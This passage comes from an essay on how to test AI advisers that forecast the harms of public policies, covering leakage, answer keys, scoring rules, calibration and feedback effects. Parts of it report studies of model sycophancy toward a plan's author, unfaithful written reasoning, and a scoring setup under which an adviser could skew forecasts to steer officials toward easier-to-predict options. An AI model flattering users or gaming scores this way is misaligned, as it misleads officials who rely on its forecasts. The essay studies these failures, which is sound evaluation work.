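Some researchers test for memorization directly by asking the model for the published result. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) flags a study as possibly memorized if the model's answer is within 0.05 SD of the published effect. But a good forecaster can come that close without having seen the result. GPT-6 Astra's median error on trials it could not have seen was 0.053 SD, so this test would have flagged nearly half of those forecasts. A wrong answer doesn't rule out memorization either, because the model might recall the result when given a different prompt.

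A current adviser's accuracy can be measured reliably only on results published after its model was trained. Older cases are useful for practising the procedure and can be altered to make new test cases. Models trained only on text from before an intervention can show which harms were foreseeable at the time.

### Naming a harm and estimating it

An adviser may estimate a harm well when asked about it but fail to think of it unprompted, so thinking of harms and estimating them need separate scores. The tester first asks an open question, so that questions about specific outcomes can't reveal the answers: "List up to ten effects that this change could have outside its stated aims." The tester caps the list because a longer one would include more of the real effects by chance. In a new session, the tester then asks every adviser about the same specific outcomes, whether or not it named them.

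Some of those outcomes must be ones that did not change. If the tester asks only about harms that happened, a model can do well by always predicting harm. The best decoys are outcomes that evaluators measured and found unaffected. For example, a test on phone pouches could ask about attendance, which barely changed nationally, as well as suspensions. A plausible harm that nobody measured can't serve as a decoy, because it may have happened.

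Comparing the two scores shows what help the adviser needs. If it estimates well but names few of the real harms, people who know the program should list the possible harms. If it names many but estimates badly, it can still suggest what to measure.

### Judging predictions written in free text

Before running the model, the tester writes down each documented effect, with the group affected, the outcome, the direction and the period. Judges then decide which predictions match which effects, a step that numerical estimates don't need because they can be checked directly against a number. The judges should not know whether a prediction came from a person, a model or a stock list, and all predictions should be in the same format so that style doesn't reveal the source.

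The test needs a written standard for what counts as a match between a prediction and a documented effect. Vivalt had reviewers who hadn't seen the forecasts score how well each forecasting question matched each reported result, from 0 to 100, and required at least 60. Those questions each specified an outcome, so the method can't be applied directly to a free list of predictions. The strict and relaxed judgments that Luo and colleagues used for historical events are easier to adapt. For the reformulation of OxyContin, the documented effect might be "more heroin deaths in states where misuse had been common."

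| Prediction | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| People who can't crush the tablets will switch to heroin, and more will die of overdoses | Match | Match |
| Some users will move to other, more dangerous drugs | No match | Match |
| The change may have unintended effects on vulnerable people | No match | No match |

The strict count gives a lower bound on what the adviser foresaw, and the relaxed count gives an upper bound. Several predictions that match the same effect should count as one.

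The third prediction in the table is so vague that it would fit almost any policy. To find out how often vague predictions match by luck, the tester can shuffle the cases, so that the judges compare the predictions for one intervention with the documented effects of another. Suppose the predictions match 40% of the effects when the cases are paired correctly and 25% when they are shuffled. Then only 15 of the 40 percentage points reflect anything specific to the intervention.

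When a prediction has no match, judges should record whether evaluators measured the outcome and found no change, or never measured it. A harm that nobody measured may still have occurred, so counting every such prediction as a false alarm would penalize an adviser for gaps in the research.

At least two people should judge each prediction, with a third to settle disagreements. On a large test, a language model could do the first round of scoring, but it may recognise the case and fill in a vague prediction with details from its training data. Luo and colleagues used a Gemini model both to select events and to score the answers, and acknowledge that this biased their test towards events the model had information about. Having people score a sample would show how much the model's scores differ from theirs.

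### When the evaluations disagree

The answer key has to list what counts as true separately for each outcome and period. Studies of ban the box conflict on employment but agree better on callbacks, so a single entry for "the effect of ban the box" would be misleading. The effect of phone pouches on well-being reversed over time, so whether a forecast that well-being will fall is right depends on the period.

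When results really conflict, the tester needs a rule for choosing between them that doesn't depend on what the adviser predicted. Vivalt looked for the earliest public results. This rule is simple, hard to manipulate and makes leakage easier to date, but early results can be wrong. Welsh and Rocque used the latest follow-up, which catches delayed harm but may lose participants. For a test of harm, it makes sense to prefer a systematic review where one exists, and otherwise the study with the best comparison group. If two credible studies still conflict, as they do about pedestrians in Toronto, the tester can label the outcome "disputed", leave it out of the main score and report the score under each answer.

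Errors in the answer key matter most when harm is rare. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1% to 5% in a set of questions whose answers were found with a search tool. Suppose that 34 of 1,000 interventions did harm, and that the key wrongly labels 3% of the other 966 as harmful. That adds 29 false harms to the 34 real ones, so nearly half of the harms in the key never happened. An adviser that correctly predicted no harm in those 29 cases would be marked wrong. It is therefore worth checking every entry marked "harm" against the original study.

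Researchers will also correct their findings after the test. The tester should date the answer key, keep the old version and rescore the saved forecasts when an entry changes. Asking the model for new forecasts would not be a fair test, because a newer version of the model may have been trained on the correction.

### A one-page test protocol

1. **Define the purpose.** Write down which adviser, which kind of intervention and which decision the test is meant to inform.
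2. **Fix the cases.** Choose a registry or complete review, a range of dates and a rule for inclusion. List every case that qualifies, including those without results. If harmful cases are oversampled, record the weights.
3. **Separate the roles.** One person reads the results and writes the key. Another, who hasn't seen them, prepares the case files.
4. **Prepare the files.** Use documents from before the intervention began, with figures as published then. Describe what would have happened without it. Turn off web search, or supply a fixed archive.
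5. **Check for hints.** Ask a model to guess the results with the intervention removed. Rewrite any question whose wording gives the answer away.
6. **Check for leakage.** For the main score, use results that first became public after the model's release. Search for earlier drafts and talks. Report older cases separately, and never rely on an instruction to forget.
7. **Write the key.** Enter each outcome and period separately as harm, benefit, no clear effect, disputed or not measured. Have a second person check every harm.
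8. **Publish the plan.** Register the cases, prompts, matching standard and scoring rule before running anything.
9. **Ask the open question.** In a new session, request up to ten effects outside the stated aims, each with a group, outcome, direction and period. Save the full answer.
10. **Ask for estimates.** In another new session, give the same list of outcomes to every adviser, including outcomes that didn't change. Request a middle estimate, an 80% range and a probability of harm.
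11. **Run the comparisons.** Put the same questions to a panel of people with the same files. Add a stock list of common side effects and a forecast based only on the base rate.
12. **Judge blind.** Have two people match the predictions by the strict and relaxed standards, then repeat the matching with shuffled cases.
13. **Keep everything.** Save the model's version, the date, the prompts and the answers. Find new cases before testing the next version.

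## Scoring the warnings

After a test, every program falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the adviser flagged it as harmful and whether it did harm. Suppose 34 of 1,000 programs do harm, about the rate of harmful results in the crime-prevention reviews. Suppose also that an adviser flags 80% of the harmful programs and 10% of the rest.

| | Did harm | Did no harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
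| Flagged | 27 | 97 | 124 |
| Not flagged | 7 | 869 | 876 |
| Total | 34 | 966 | 1,000 |

Three measures come straight from this table:

recall = harmful programs flagged ÷ all harmful programs = 27 ÷ 34 ≈ 0.80

precision = harmful programs flagged ÷ all programs flagged = 27 ÷ 124 ≈ 0.22

false-alarm rate = harmless programs flagged ÷ all harmless programs = 97 ÷ 966 ≈ 0.10

Only 22% of the warnings are right, even though the adviser catches most of the harmful programs and seldom flags a harmless one. Harmless programs outnumber harmful ones by 28 to one, so flagging even 10% of them produces many false warnings. If the false-alarm rate fell to 1%, there would be about 10 false warnings, and 74% of all warnings would be right. Catching all 34 harmful programs without lowering the false-alarm rate would raise that share only to 26%.

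The names of these measures are easy to confuse. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, use "false alarm rate" for the share of warnings that turn out to be false, which is 78% here. A reader told that an adviser has a false alarm rate of 10% needs to know which measure it is.

Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is a poor guide when harm is rare, because a forecaster who never predicts harm is nearly always right. In the 1880s, the American meteorologist John Finley made tornado forecasts that were right 96.6% of the time, but forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. Yet Finley correctly forecast 28 of 51 tornadoes, while someone who always forecast "no tornado" would have missed all 51.

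### Scoring probabilities

An adviser that gives a probability of harm tells an official more than one that only raises a flag. To check its calibration, the tester sorts the forecasts into groups with similar probabilities and calculates for each group:

calibration gap = average stated probability − share of programs that did harm

A well-calibrated adviser has gaps close to zero. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) reports this comparison for 85 rain forecasts. It rained half the time when the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, and 7% of the time when they put it below 20%. They could tell wet periods from dry ones, but their high probabilities were much too high.

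Good calibration isn't enough, because an adviser that answered "3.4%" for all 1,000 programs would be perfectly calibrated. The Brier score also takes account of how well the forecasts separate harmful programs from harmless ones:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the program did harm and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. (Brier's original formula gives values twice as large.)

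Always answering "3.4%" earns a Brier score of 0.033. That looks excellent next to the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by always answering "50%", but it gives an official no help in choosing between programs. In JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide to judging forecasts, meteorologists point out that the rarer an event is, the easier it is to get a good Brier score without any skill. They recommend comparing the score with that of a simple baseline:

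skill = 1 − (adviser's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

A skill of zero means no improvement on the baseline, 1 is perfect, and a negative number means the baseline was better. If the adviser in the table gives each flagged program a 22% chance of harm and every other program 0.8%, the actual rates of harm in the two groups, its Brier score is 0.028 and its skill is 0.15. If it gives the same flagged programs 80% and the others 0%, its Brier score is 0.070, more than twice the baseline's. Recall and precision are the same in both cases because the flags are the same, so an official could still use the flags in the second case, but not the probabilities.

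An adviser should have to beat the rate of harm for each type of program, since anyone could look that up. In the crime-prevention reviews, a forecaster who knew only those rates, such as 15.6% for boot camps, would have had a Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.037 for someone who gave every study the overall rate. That is a skill of 8% without reading anything about the individual programs, though this figure is somewhat inflated because the rates come from the same studies being forecast.

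### Advisers that list everything

An adviser can raise its recall by giving more warnings. Suppose evaluators have documented four side effects of a housing rule. One adviser names 10 possible effects, including three of the four, and another names 80, including all four. The first has a recall of 75% and a precision of 30%, while the second has a recall of 100% and a precision of 5%. An official who has time to look into only 10 possibilities would do better with the first list.

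A cap on the number of warnings, like the ten effects allowed in the test protocol, prevents this. The size of the cap still matters. When Shu let a simulator flag three risks per policy instead of two, the simulator's recall rose by 10.5 percentage points and its precision fell by the same amount. A sensible cap is the number of warnings that the official's staff could investigate.

Requiring a probability for each warning also works, as long as the tester scores every adviser on the same outcomes and counts an unlisted effect as a forecast of 0%. Suppose an adviser pads its list with effects that happen 2% of the time and gives each a probability of 30%. Its average squared error on those effects is about 0.10, compared with 0.02 if it had left them out. Listing them at 2% would not worsen its score, but the official could then sort the list by probability and ignore the effects at the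 bottom.

Probabilities also allow a fairer comparison between advisers that warn rarely and advisers that warn often. The tester can turn the probabilities into flags at any cut-off, and a lower cut-off raises both recall and the false-alarm rate. Two advisers' recall is comparable only at cut-offs that give them the same false-alarm rate.

### How little a small test settles

If an adviser catches 16 of 20 harmful cases, its measured recall is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 58% to 92%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value in about 95% of tests. The adviser might therefore miss anywhere from about two in five harms to fewer than one in ten. If it caught 160 of 200, the interval would narrow to between 74% and 85%, but the tester would need about ten times as many studies.

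Precision is at least as uncertain. Suppose the adviser also flags 10 of 110 harmless cases. The interval for its false-alarm rate then runs from 5% to 16%. Even if we knew its recall was exactly 80%, its precision at a base rate of 3.4% could be from about 15% to 36%.

Small tests are also bad at ranking advisers. Suppose one adviser catches 16 of the 20 harms and another catches 13 of those 16 and no others. They disagree on only three cases, and if they were equally good, one of them would do better on all three by chance one time in four.

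### When a warning justifies a delay

Whether an official should delay a program depends on the probability of harm and on the cost of being wrong in either direction. Let *p* be the probability of harm, *H* the harm that a delay would avoid if the program is harmful, and *D* the cost of delaying a good program. On average, delay is worthwhile when:

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *D*, or equivalently *p* > *D* ÷ (*D* + *H*)

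Suppose a six-month delay to a good job-training program costs $1 million in lost benefits, and delaying a harmful one to redesign it avoids $4 million of harm. The threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. *H* includes only the harm that the delay is expected to avoid. If the program would do $8 million of harm and the redesign has a 50% chance of fixing it, *H* is $4 million.

Medical researchers use the same reasoning. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

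The next table applies the rule to the adviser that flags 124 of 1,000 programs, with *D* fixed at $1 million. The last two columns give the total gain or loss compared with never delaying anything.

| Harm avoided by delaying a harmful program | Threshold | Delay all 1,000 | Delay only the 124 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | 25% | −$864 million | −$16 million |
| $4 million | 20% | −$830 million | +$11 million |
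| $10 million | 9% | −$626 million | +$173 million |
| $40 million | 2.4% | +$394 million | +$983 million |

A flagged program has a 22% chance of doing harm, so officials should ignore the flags in the first row and act on them in the others. In the last row the threshold is below the base rate, so without an adviser officials would do best to delay every program. The adviser is useful there because it identifies 876 programs that can go ahead with little risk.

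Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, derives a general condition for when acting on warnings is better than never acting. In the terms used here:

recall ÷ false-alarm rate > (*D* ÷ *H*) × (harmless programs ÷ harmful programs)

The adviser's ratio is 80 ÷ 10, or 8. The required ratio is 7.1 when *H* is $4 million and 9.5 when *H* is $3 million, and it rises as the harm becomes rarer.

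These calculations minimise the average loss, but an official who mainly fears a disaster should accept more false alarms. In Stephenson's main example, a hazard strikes one time in 30 and protection costs a tenth of the damage. The average loss is lowest at a false-alarm rate of 8%, but the losses in an unusually bad period are lowest at 23%.

Even a good adviser can give mostly false alarms if its threshold for warning is low. Roulston and Smith show this with the boy who cried wolf. Each time the villagers run to help, they lose $60 of working time whether or not there is a wolf, and an attack would cost them $600 in sheep. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever the chance of an attack is above 10%, even though up to 90% of his cries could then be false.

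The best threshold for issuing a warning changes if false alarms make people stop listening. Roulston and Smith modelled users who respond less often when warnings are issued at lower probabilities. In one case, acting cost only 1% of the loss it prevented, but the best threshold rose to about 30%. Raising the threshold helped much less when confident forecasts were rare and users were very intolerant of false alarms. Roulston and Smith prefer that forecasters state their honest probability and let each user choose when to act. An AI adviser can also leave that choice to its users, since a ministry and a school district will rarely have the same costs.

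### Warnings that officials heed

In a test on past interventions, the AI adviser's forecasts could not have influenced officials. Once officials start using the adviser, a warning that helps them prevent harm can be scored as a false alarm. Suppose they redesign all 124 flagged programs and prevent harm in 20 of the 27 that would have caused it. Seven harmful programs then remain among those flagged, and there are still seven among the rest. Measured recall falls from 80% to 50%, and precision from 22% to 6%, although the forecasts are the same.

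Hospitals have this problem with models that predict which patients will get worse. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated doctors who treat more patients because of a model's alerts. When the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, the model's recall appeared about 40% lower than it was, and its precision about 65% lower. A hospital that relied on those figures might abandon a model that was saving lives.

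A forecast can also be wrongly scored as correct because people acted on it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that gives certain patients less than a 10% chance of survival. Doctors therefore withhold an intensive treatment, the patients die, and the forecast looks right. A social program could fail in the same way if a warning led its funders to cut the staff.

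The public makes the same mistake when it judges policies. Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025) points out that few people credit the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that cut the use of ozone-depleting chemicals, with preventing skin cancers.

The share of unflagged programs that turn out well remains a valid measure if officials leave those programs alone. Ansari and colleagues show that what people do about the flagged cases does not affect this share. In the example, 869 of the 876 unflagged programs do no harm, however many of the flagged ones officials redesign. Officials can use this figure to check whether the adviser has started to miss more harms, but not whether its warnings are justified.

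The simplest remedy is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible design. For a school phone ban, the adviser might put the chance of a rise in suspensions at 60% if principals may suspend students and 15% if teachers may only confiscate phones. If the district chooses confiscation, the tester scores the 15% forecast and marks the 60% forecast "not tested". *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves that such conditional forecasts can be correct even where no unconditional forecast could be, provided that the forecast affects the outcome only by influencing which design is chosen.

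But nobody checks the forecast for the rejected design, so an adviser can distort it without penalty. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example in which this improves the adviser's score. Suppose design A has a 50% chance of success and design B has 25%, and officials choose whichever has the higher forecast. An honest adviser leads them to A and has an expected Brier score of 0.25. An adviser that falsely gives A only 20% leads them to B, which is easier to predict, and gets a better (lower) expected score of about 0.19. If a developer trained a language model to improve such scores, the training could favour forecasts that steer officials towards predictable options, even without the model intending it.

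Boeken and colleagues also consider scoring the adviser by how well the chosen option turns out. This removes the reward for steering officials to the worse design, but the adviser could still get full marks with inaccurate probabilities if they led to the right choice.

Officials could test both forecasts by using a lottery to choose four-fifths of the flagged programs, redesigning those, and letting the rest go ahead as planned. About 25 of the 124 programs would keep their original design, and the tester would count each of them five times to represent the whole group. The lottery is acceptable only if the suspected harm is mild or reversible and officials are unsure whether the warning is right. With only 25 programs, the estimate of precision would be rough.

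Where a lottery would be wrong, officials may be able to test the original design on a small scale first. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists outcomes measured before the decision as one of the known ways to score advice that people always follow. Testers could also estimate how many harms the redesigns prevented and add them back to the count of correct warnings. If good evidence showed that the redesigns had prevented 20 harms, precision would return to 22%. Ansari and colleagues' correction works this way, but it is only as accurate as the estimate.

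In *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, Babichenko (2026) asks whether an outsider who sees only the results of decisions can tell whether the decision-maker or the adviser is better informed. For projects that the decision-maker either accepts or rejects, a scoring test can identify the better-informed party if the adviser speaks before the decision-maker or at the same time, but no such test can if the adviser speaks after the decision. An agency that wants to know whether its adviser is any good should therefore save each forecast, with its date and the version of the plan, before announcing what it will do.

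## How overconfidence arises in models and in the people they advise

An official usually has to act on a forecast before anyone can score it, so it matters a lot how confident the forecast sounds. Forecasters are overconfident if they are right less often than their stated probabilities imply, or if their ranges are too narrow. Language models and the people who read their answers can both be overconfident, and they can reinforce each other's overconfidence. A model may endorse a plan that its author plainly likes, and the author may take the endorsement as independent support.

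### Stated probabilities

In Vivalt's study of economics trials, most models' 80% ranges contained about 80% of the results. Models have often been less well calibrated on other questions. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, most from 2024 and 2025, on questions including science trivia, reading comprehension and logic puzzles. On average, the models gave their answers an 88% chance of being right, but only 79% were. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people tend to be.

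One set of questions varied only in difficulty. The models guessed the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age, and estimated the chance that the guess was close enough. When "close enough" meant within one year, they estimated an average chance of 34%, but the true chance was below 10%. When it meant within 20 years, they estimated 80%, and the true chance was 92%. Their confidence rose as the questions got easier, but not by enough. The five models trained to reason before answering did much better, with an average confidence of 53.5% against a true chance of 54.2%.

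More reasoning doesn't always make models better calibrated. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on 300 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 12 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and almost 40 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models were fairly well calibrated on events they gave less than a 10% chance, but overconfident about events they rated likely.

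For football matches, by contrast, *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found no consistent bias in the probabilities. As with individual human experts, a model's confidence helped show which of its forecasts were more likely to be right. The most confident group of forecasts was right 73% of the time and the least confident group 50%. Football may suit models because thousands of similar matches are on record, whereas few policies have a comparable record.

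A model can also overstate its chances of success even when it ranks them well. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open mathematics problems that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. On the 87 problems that passed the researchers' checks, it gave itself an average chance of 62% and solved 10%. But it did better on the problems it was most confident about, solving four of the 17 to which it had given at least a 75% chance, compared with five of the other 70. If models' warnings about policy followed the same pattern, officials could use the probabilities to decide which warning to investigate first, but not to calculate whether a delay is worthwhile.

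### Rare harms and unfamiliar policies

Good calibration on trials and a small average error can both hide a complete failure to predict rare harms. Suppose an adviser gives 80% ranges for the results of 1,000 programs, 34 of which do harm. Its ranges contain 792 of the 966 harmless results and none of the 34 harmful ones. Overall, they contain 79% of the results, so close to the intended 80% that the adviser looks extremely well calibrated.

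Small probabilities are also hard to check. Suppose an adviser gives each of 100 programs a 3% chance of harm, and the true chance is 6%. About one time in seven, three or fewer of the programs will do harm, and the adviser will seem right or even too pessimistic.

Simulations avoid this problem because researchers can replay the same situation many times and count how often an event occurs. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) gave 24 models written reports on simulated cities and asked about events such as disasters. On 940 questions about rare events, the true probability averaged 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, with more capable models overestimating less.

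Some of this excess arises because the researchers chose to ask about events that the replays had shown to be rare, and any forecaster with incomplete information will overestimate the chance of some of them. The models also ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so the excess may be smaller in an adviser that an official would use.

The same study found an error in the opposite direction when models forecast quantities. Outcomes should exceed the 75th percentile of a forecast 25% of the time. They exceeded it 56% of the time at the longest horizon in a strategy game, and 82% of the time after 20 weeks in historical measles seasons. An adviser with both faults would overstate the chance of a rare harm and understate how large it could become.

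Policies unlike any in the record are even harder to forecast. Before August 2010, all data on OxyContin misuse came from years when people could crush the tablets. A forecast range based on the variation in heroin deaths over those years would have been too narrow, even if similar ranges had worked well before. Michael and colleagues suggest that models, like people, are overconfident partly because they lack relevant knowledge and have no sign that it is missing. A detailed study plan reduces that problem for a trial, but a new national rule may change prices, illegal markets or other agencies' behaviour in ways that no document describes.

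### Agreement with the proposer

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its users or flatter their work. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini comment on arguments, mathematical work and poems, with and without a remark from the user. Leaving out ties, the feedback was more positive 95% of the time when the user said "I really like" the work, and 80% of the time when the user claimed to have written it. If the remarks had made no difference, both figures would have been about 50%. Instructing the model to put accuracy before agreement lowered the figures to 65% and 64%. Officials who ask a model about their own plan usually reveal both that they like it and that it is theirs.

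Models differ in how they respond to a user's political leaning. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) asked six models 50 public policy questions, posing as a user who leaned towards one side and wanted help thinking the question through. GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral 14B and Qwen3.8-27B mostly supported the user's side. Grok 4.6 pushed more towards the side it had picked when the researchers made it choose. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B gave no verdict in about 88% of their replies.

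All six models argued either side at nearly full strength when the researchers simply asked for the best case for it. A persuasive memo from a model is therefore no evidence that the plan is good. The model's own leaning is also hard to spot. Across 220 questions on policy and other subjects, only 15% of the replies that criticised the user's position presented a view as the model's own.

These questions had no right answer, so a forecast of heroin deaths might not shift as much as an opinion on student debt. But the test by He that used an invented analyst consensus showed that a remark in the prompt can also change answers about measured effects.

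Sycophancy is harder to notice when the answer looks expert. In *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation, models started from the client's unverified account and used real legal knowledge to support it. An AI adviser could do the same with a ministry's account of why its plan will work. The answer might then repeat the ministry's mistaken assumption even if every fact the adviser added was correct.

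### Explanations for effects that did not occur

A detailed causal story makes a forecast more convincing, but models can produce such stories for effects that don't exist. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) gave models scenarios in which the evidence showed no link between a supposed cause and an outcome. The models inferred causal links anyway, and did so at least as readily when the researchers used made-up variables, so knowledge about the real world can't explain the error.

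*CLEAR-3K* (2025) points to one possible reason. Models were more likely to accept that one statement explained another when the two shared vocabulary. Larger models recognised more of the valid explanations, but shared vocabulary also misled them more often. A plan to reduce truancy by texting parents shares many words with a report that truancy fell, whether or not the texts caused the fall.

A model's written reasoning may not reveal that its answer is unreliable. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found cases in which a model answered "no" to two logically opposite questions and gave a coherent argument each time. Someone who read only one of the answers would have had no reason to doubt it.

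Asking the model to explain a mistake does not help much either. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to match written answers to their writers' ages and then explained their errors. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, citing stereotypes as a cause in 68 of 114 sessions. Yet in separate sessions it had the lowest accuracy of the six and the highest stated confidence. If an official challenges a forecast and the model responds with a thoughtful account of its bias, the official therefore has little reason to trust the revised forecast more.

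### Do people forecast better with AI advice?

In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) showed nearly 300 managers and executives recent share prices for the chip maker Nvidia and asked them to predict the price a month later. Half then asked ChatGPT questions, and the other half talked to their peers. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and confident, and their predictions got worse. Discussions with peers led to more cautious and more accurate predictions.

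The accuracy result is weak evidence about AI advice in general, because everyone was predicting the price of a single stock. If Nvidia had done unusually well that month, the optimists might have seemed more accurate. The rise in confidence is stronger evidence, since it doesn't depend on how the price moved.

ChatGPT's answers may have encouraged people to expect past trends to continue. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that the researchers chose Nvidia because its share price had risen so much. *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (Markus' Academy, 2026) summarises a talk by the finance professor Clifton Green, who found that models asked to rank shares rely strongly on past returns. Changing the prompt reduced this reliance only modestly.

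Other experiments have been more favourable. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a preregistered study in which an AI assistant made people's forecasts more accurate, even when the researchers prompted the assistant to be overconfident. The study didn't establish why. Users may have picked up useful facts and ignored the assistant's confident tone, or they may have thought about the question for longer.

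AI advice doesn't always make people surer than human advice does. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), which had more than 400 participants, average confidence in a decision was 82.7 after AI advice, 83.4 after human advice and 78.7 without advice. Chance could explain all of these differences. The data favoured the view that AI and human advice affect confidence equally, but were inconclusive about whether advice raises it at all.

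Studies of AI assistance may reach different results partly because their users differ. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) notes that less skilled workers gained most from AI in some studies, while mainly experienced users benefited in others. In still others, people with access to a capable model did worse than the model would have done alone. In the paper's own pilot, users' abilities predicted the results better than the model's benchmark scores did, though some of the groups were small.

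Brief training in using an AI model can backfire. McGlauflin (2023) describes an early Boston Consulting Group experiment in which some participants had 30 minutes of training on ChatGPT, including its limitations. They did worse on a business problem than users without training, apparently because the training had made them overconfident.

Users also may not notice sycophancy. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), beginners tried to fix faulty machine-learning programs with an AI assistant. A highly sycophantic version reinforced its users' misconceptions, and they relied on it too much and performed poorly. Most of them said they had not noticed the sycophancy.

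Showing users the model's reasoning or uncertainty might reduce overreliance, but nobody seems to have tested this on people who use policy forecasts. The nearest evidence comes from *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), in which language models acted as judges and predicted how a model would answer a follow-up question. Explanations made the judges less likely to assume that the model would repeat its first answer, especially when that answer was wrong. But a fluent explanation may persuade people more than it persuades language models.

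### How model and user reinforce each other

People tend to prefer the less critical adviser. In another experiment by Naveed and Fain, 200 people discussed three policy topics, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with different versions of the same model. On average, they rated the version that put accuracy first 3.8 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.7 for trust, compared with 4.4 and 4.3 for the ordinary version. They may have disliked the accuracy-first version's tone rather than its disagreement. Michael and colleagues suggest that if people prefer confident answers, training on their ratings may teach models to express more confidence than they should.

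Participants' confidence in their opinion fell in 14% of the discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 4% for the ordinary version. But people changed their opinions about equally often with every version.

Misplaced trust in a model can make an official overconfident. Suppose an official thinks a plan has a 70% chance of working, which is odds of 7 to 3. A sycophantic model endorses 90% of the plans that would work and 80% of those that would fail. Its endorsement should multiply the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.8, which raises the chance only to 72%. If the official wrongly believes that the model endorses just 30% of bad plans, the multiplier becomes 0.9 ÷ 0.3, and the official ends up 88% sure.

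### Many agencies, one model

A human expert's mistake usually affects one decision, but a model's mistake can affect decisions in thousands of offices. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI as a new form of social influence because it is a single authoritative source that many people consult privately. Offices that receive the same advice may each think they reached their conclusion independently.

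When Vivalt repeated the same requests, GPT-6 Astra's forecasts changed by an average of 0.011 SD, far less than their average error of 0.098 SD. Ten agencies that submitted the same plan would therefore receive forecasts with nearly the same error.

Pooling such forecasts helps very little. If *n* forecasts have errors of equal size on average, and each pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, then averaging the forecasts leaves this share of the error variance:

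share left = *r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*

Averaging ten independent forecasts reduces the error variance to 10% of a single forecast's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average still has 82% of that variance, so ten forecasts are little better than one. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* notes that a weaker forecaster that makes different mistakes from the rest of the group can add more than a stronger one that makes the same mistakes. The survey also reports that discussion improved forecasts when it was between different models, but not between copies of one model.

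When states make the same error, they can also lose the warnings they would usually get from each other. Suppose each of ten states has a 20% chance of overlooking a harm. If they work independently, at least one will almost certainly spot it and can alert the others. If they all rely on one model, there may be a 20% chance that all ten will miss it.

### Picking the best forecast

An agency that funds whichever program has the best forecast will tend to be disappointed, even if the forecasts are right on average. Suppose two tutoring schemes would each raise reading scores by 0.10 SD, and each forecast is equally likely to be 0.05 SD too high or too low. Three times out of four, at least one forecast is too high, and the agency picks a scheme with a forecast of 0.15. The rest of the time both forecasts are 0.05. The winning forecast therefore averages:

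0.75 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.125 SD

With ten schemes, the highest forecast would almost always be 0.15 SD, which is 50% larger than the true effect. For the same reason, choosing the design with the lowest predicted risk leads to an underestimate of its risk. Selection may also have had this effect in Khaitan and colleagues' experiment, because the model was more likely to list problems that it overrated.

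Shrinking the forecasts by the right amount removes the bias. In Vivalt's trials, the newest models' forecasts needed little shrinking, so the option with the highest forecast should have fallen only slightly short of it. An agency comparing untested policies has no results to compare with its forecasts, so it can't work out how much to shrink them in this way.

The choice also depends on how the agency ranks the programs. Vivalt found that picking the top tenth by the high end of the forecast range, instead of by the average forecast, would change 21% to 40% of the selections. Great uncertainty about a result can by itself raise the high end of the range, so ranking programs this way favours those we know least about.

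### Long lists of risks

A report that lists 40 risks and answers each one looks thorough, but it offers no protection against a harm that isn't on the list. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a plan has a serious hidden harm, and a 60% chance that the adviser would list such a harm. Staff investigate every item and correctly rule them all out. The chance that the plan still has a hidden harm is:

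(0.10 × 0.40) ÷ (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.40) ≈ 4%

The risk has more than halved. That drop depends on how likely the list was to include the harm, not on how many items it contained. GPT-5.1 found 35% of the relevant but unemphasised indicators in Song and Li's test. If the list had the same chance of including the harm, the remaining risk would be about 7%.

### Warnings that stop good programs

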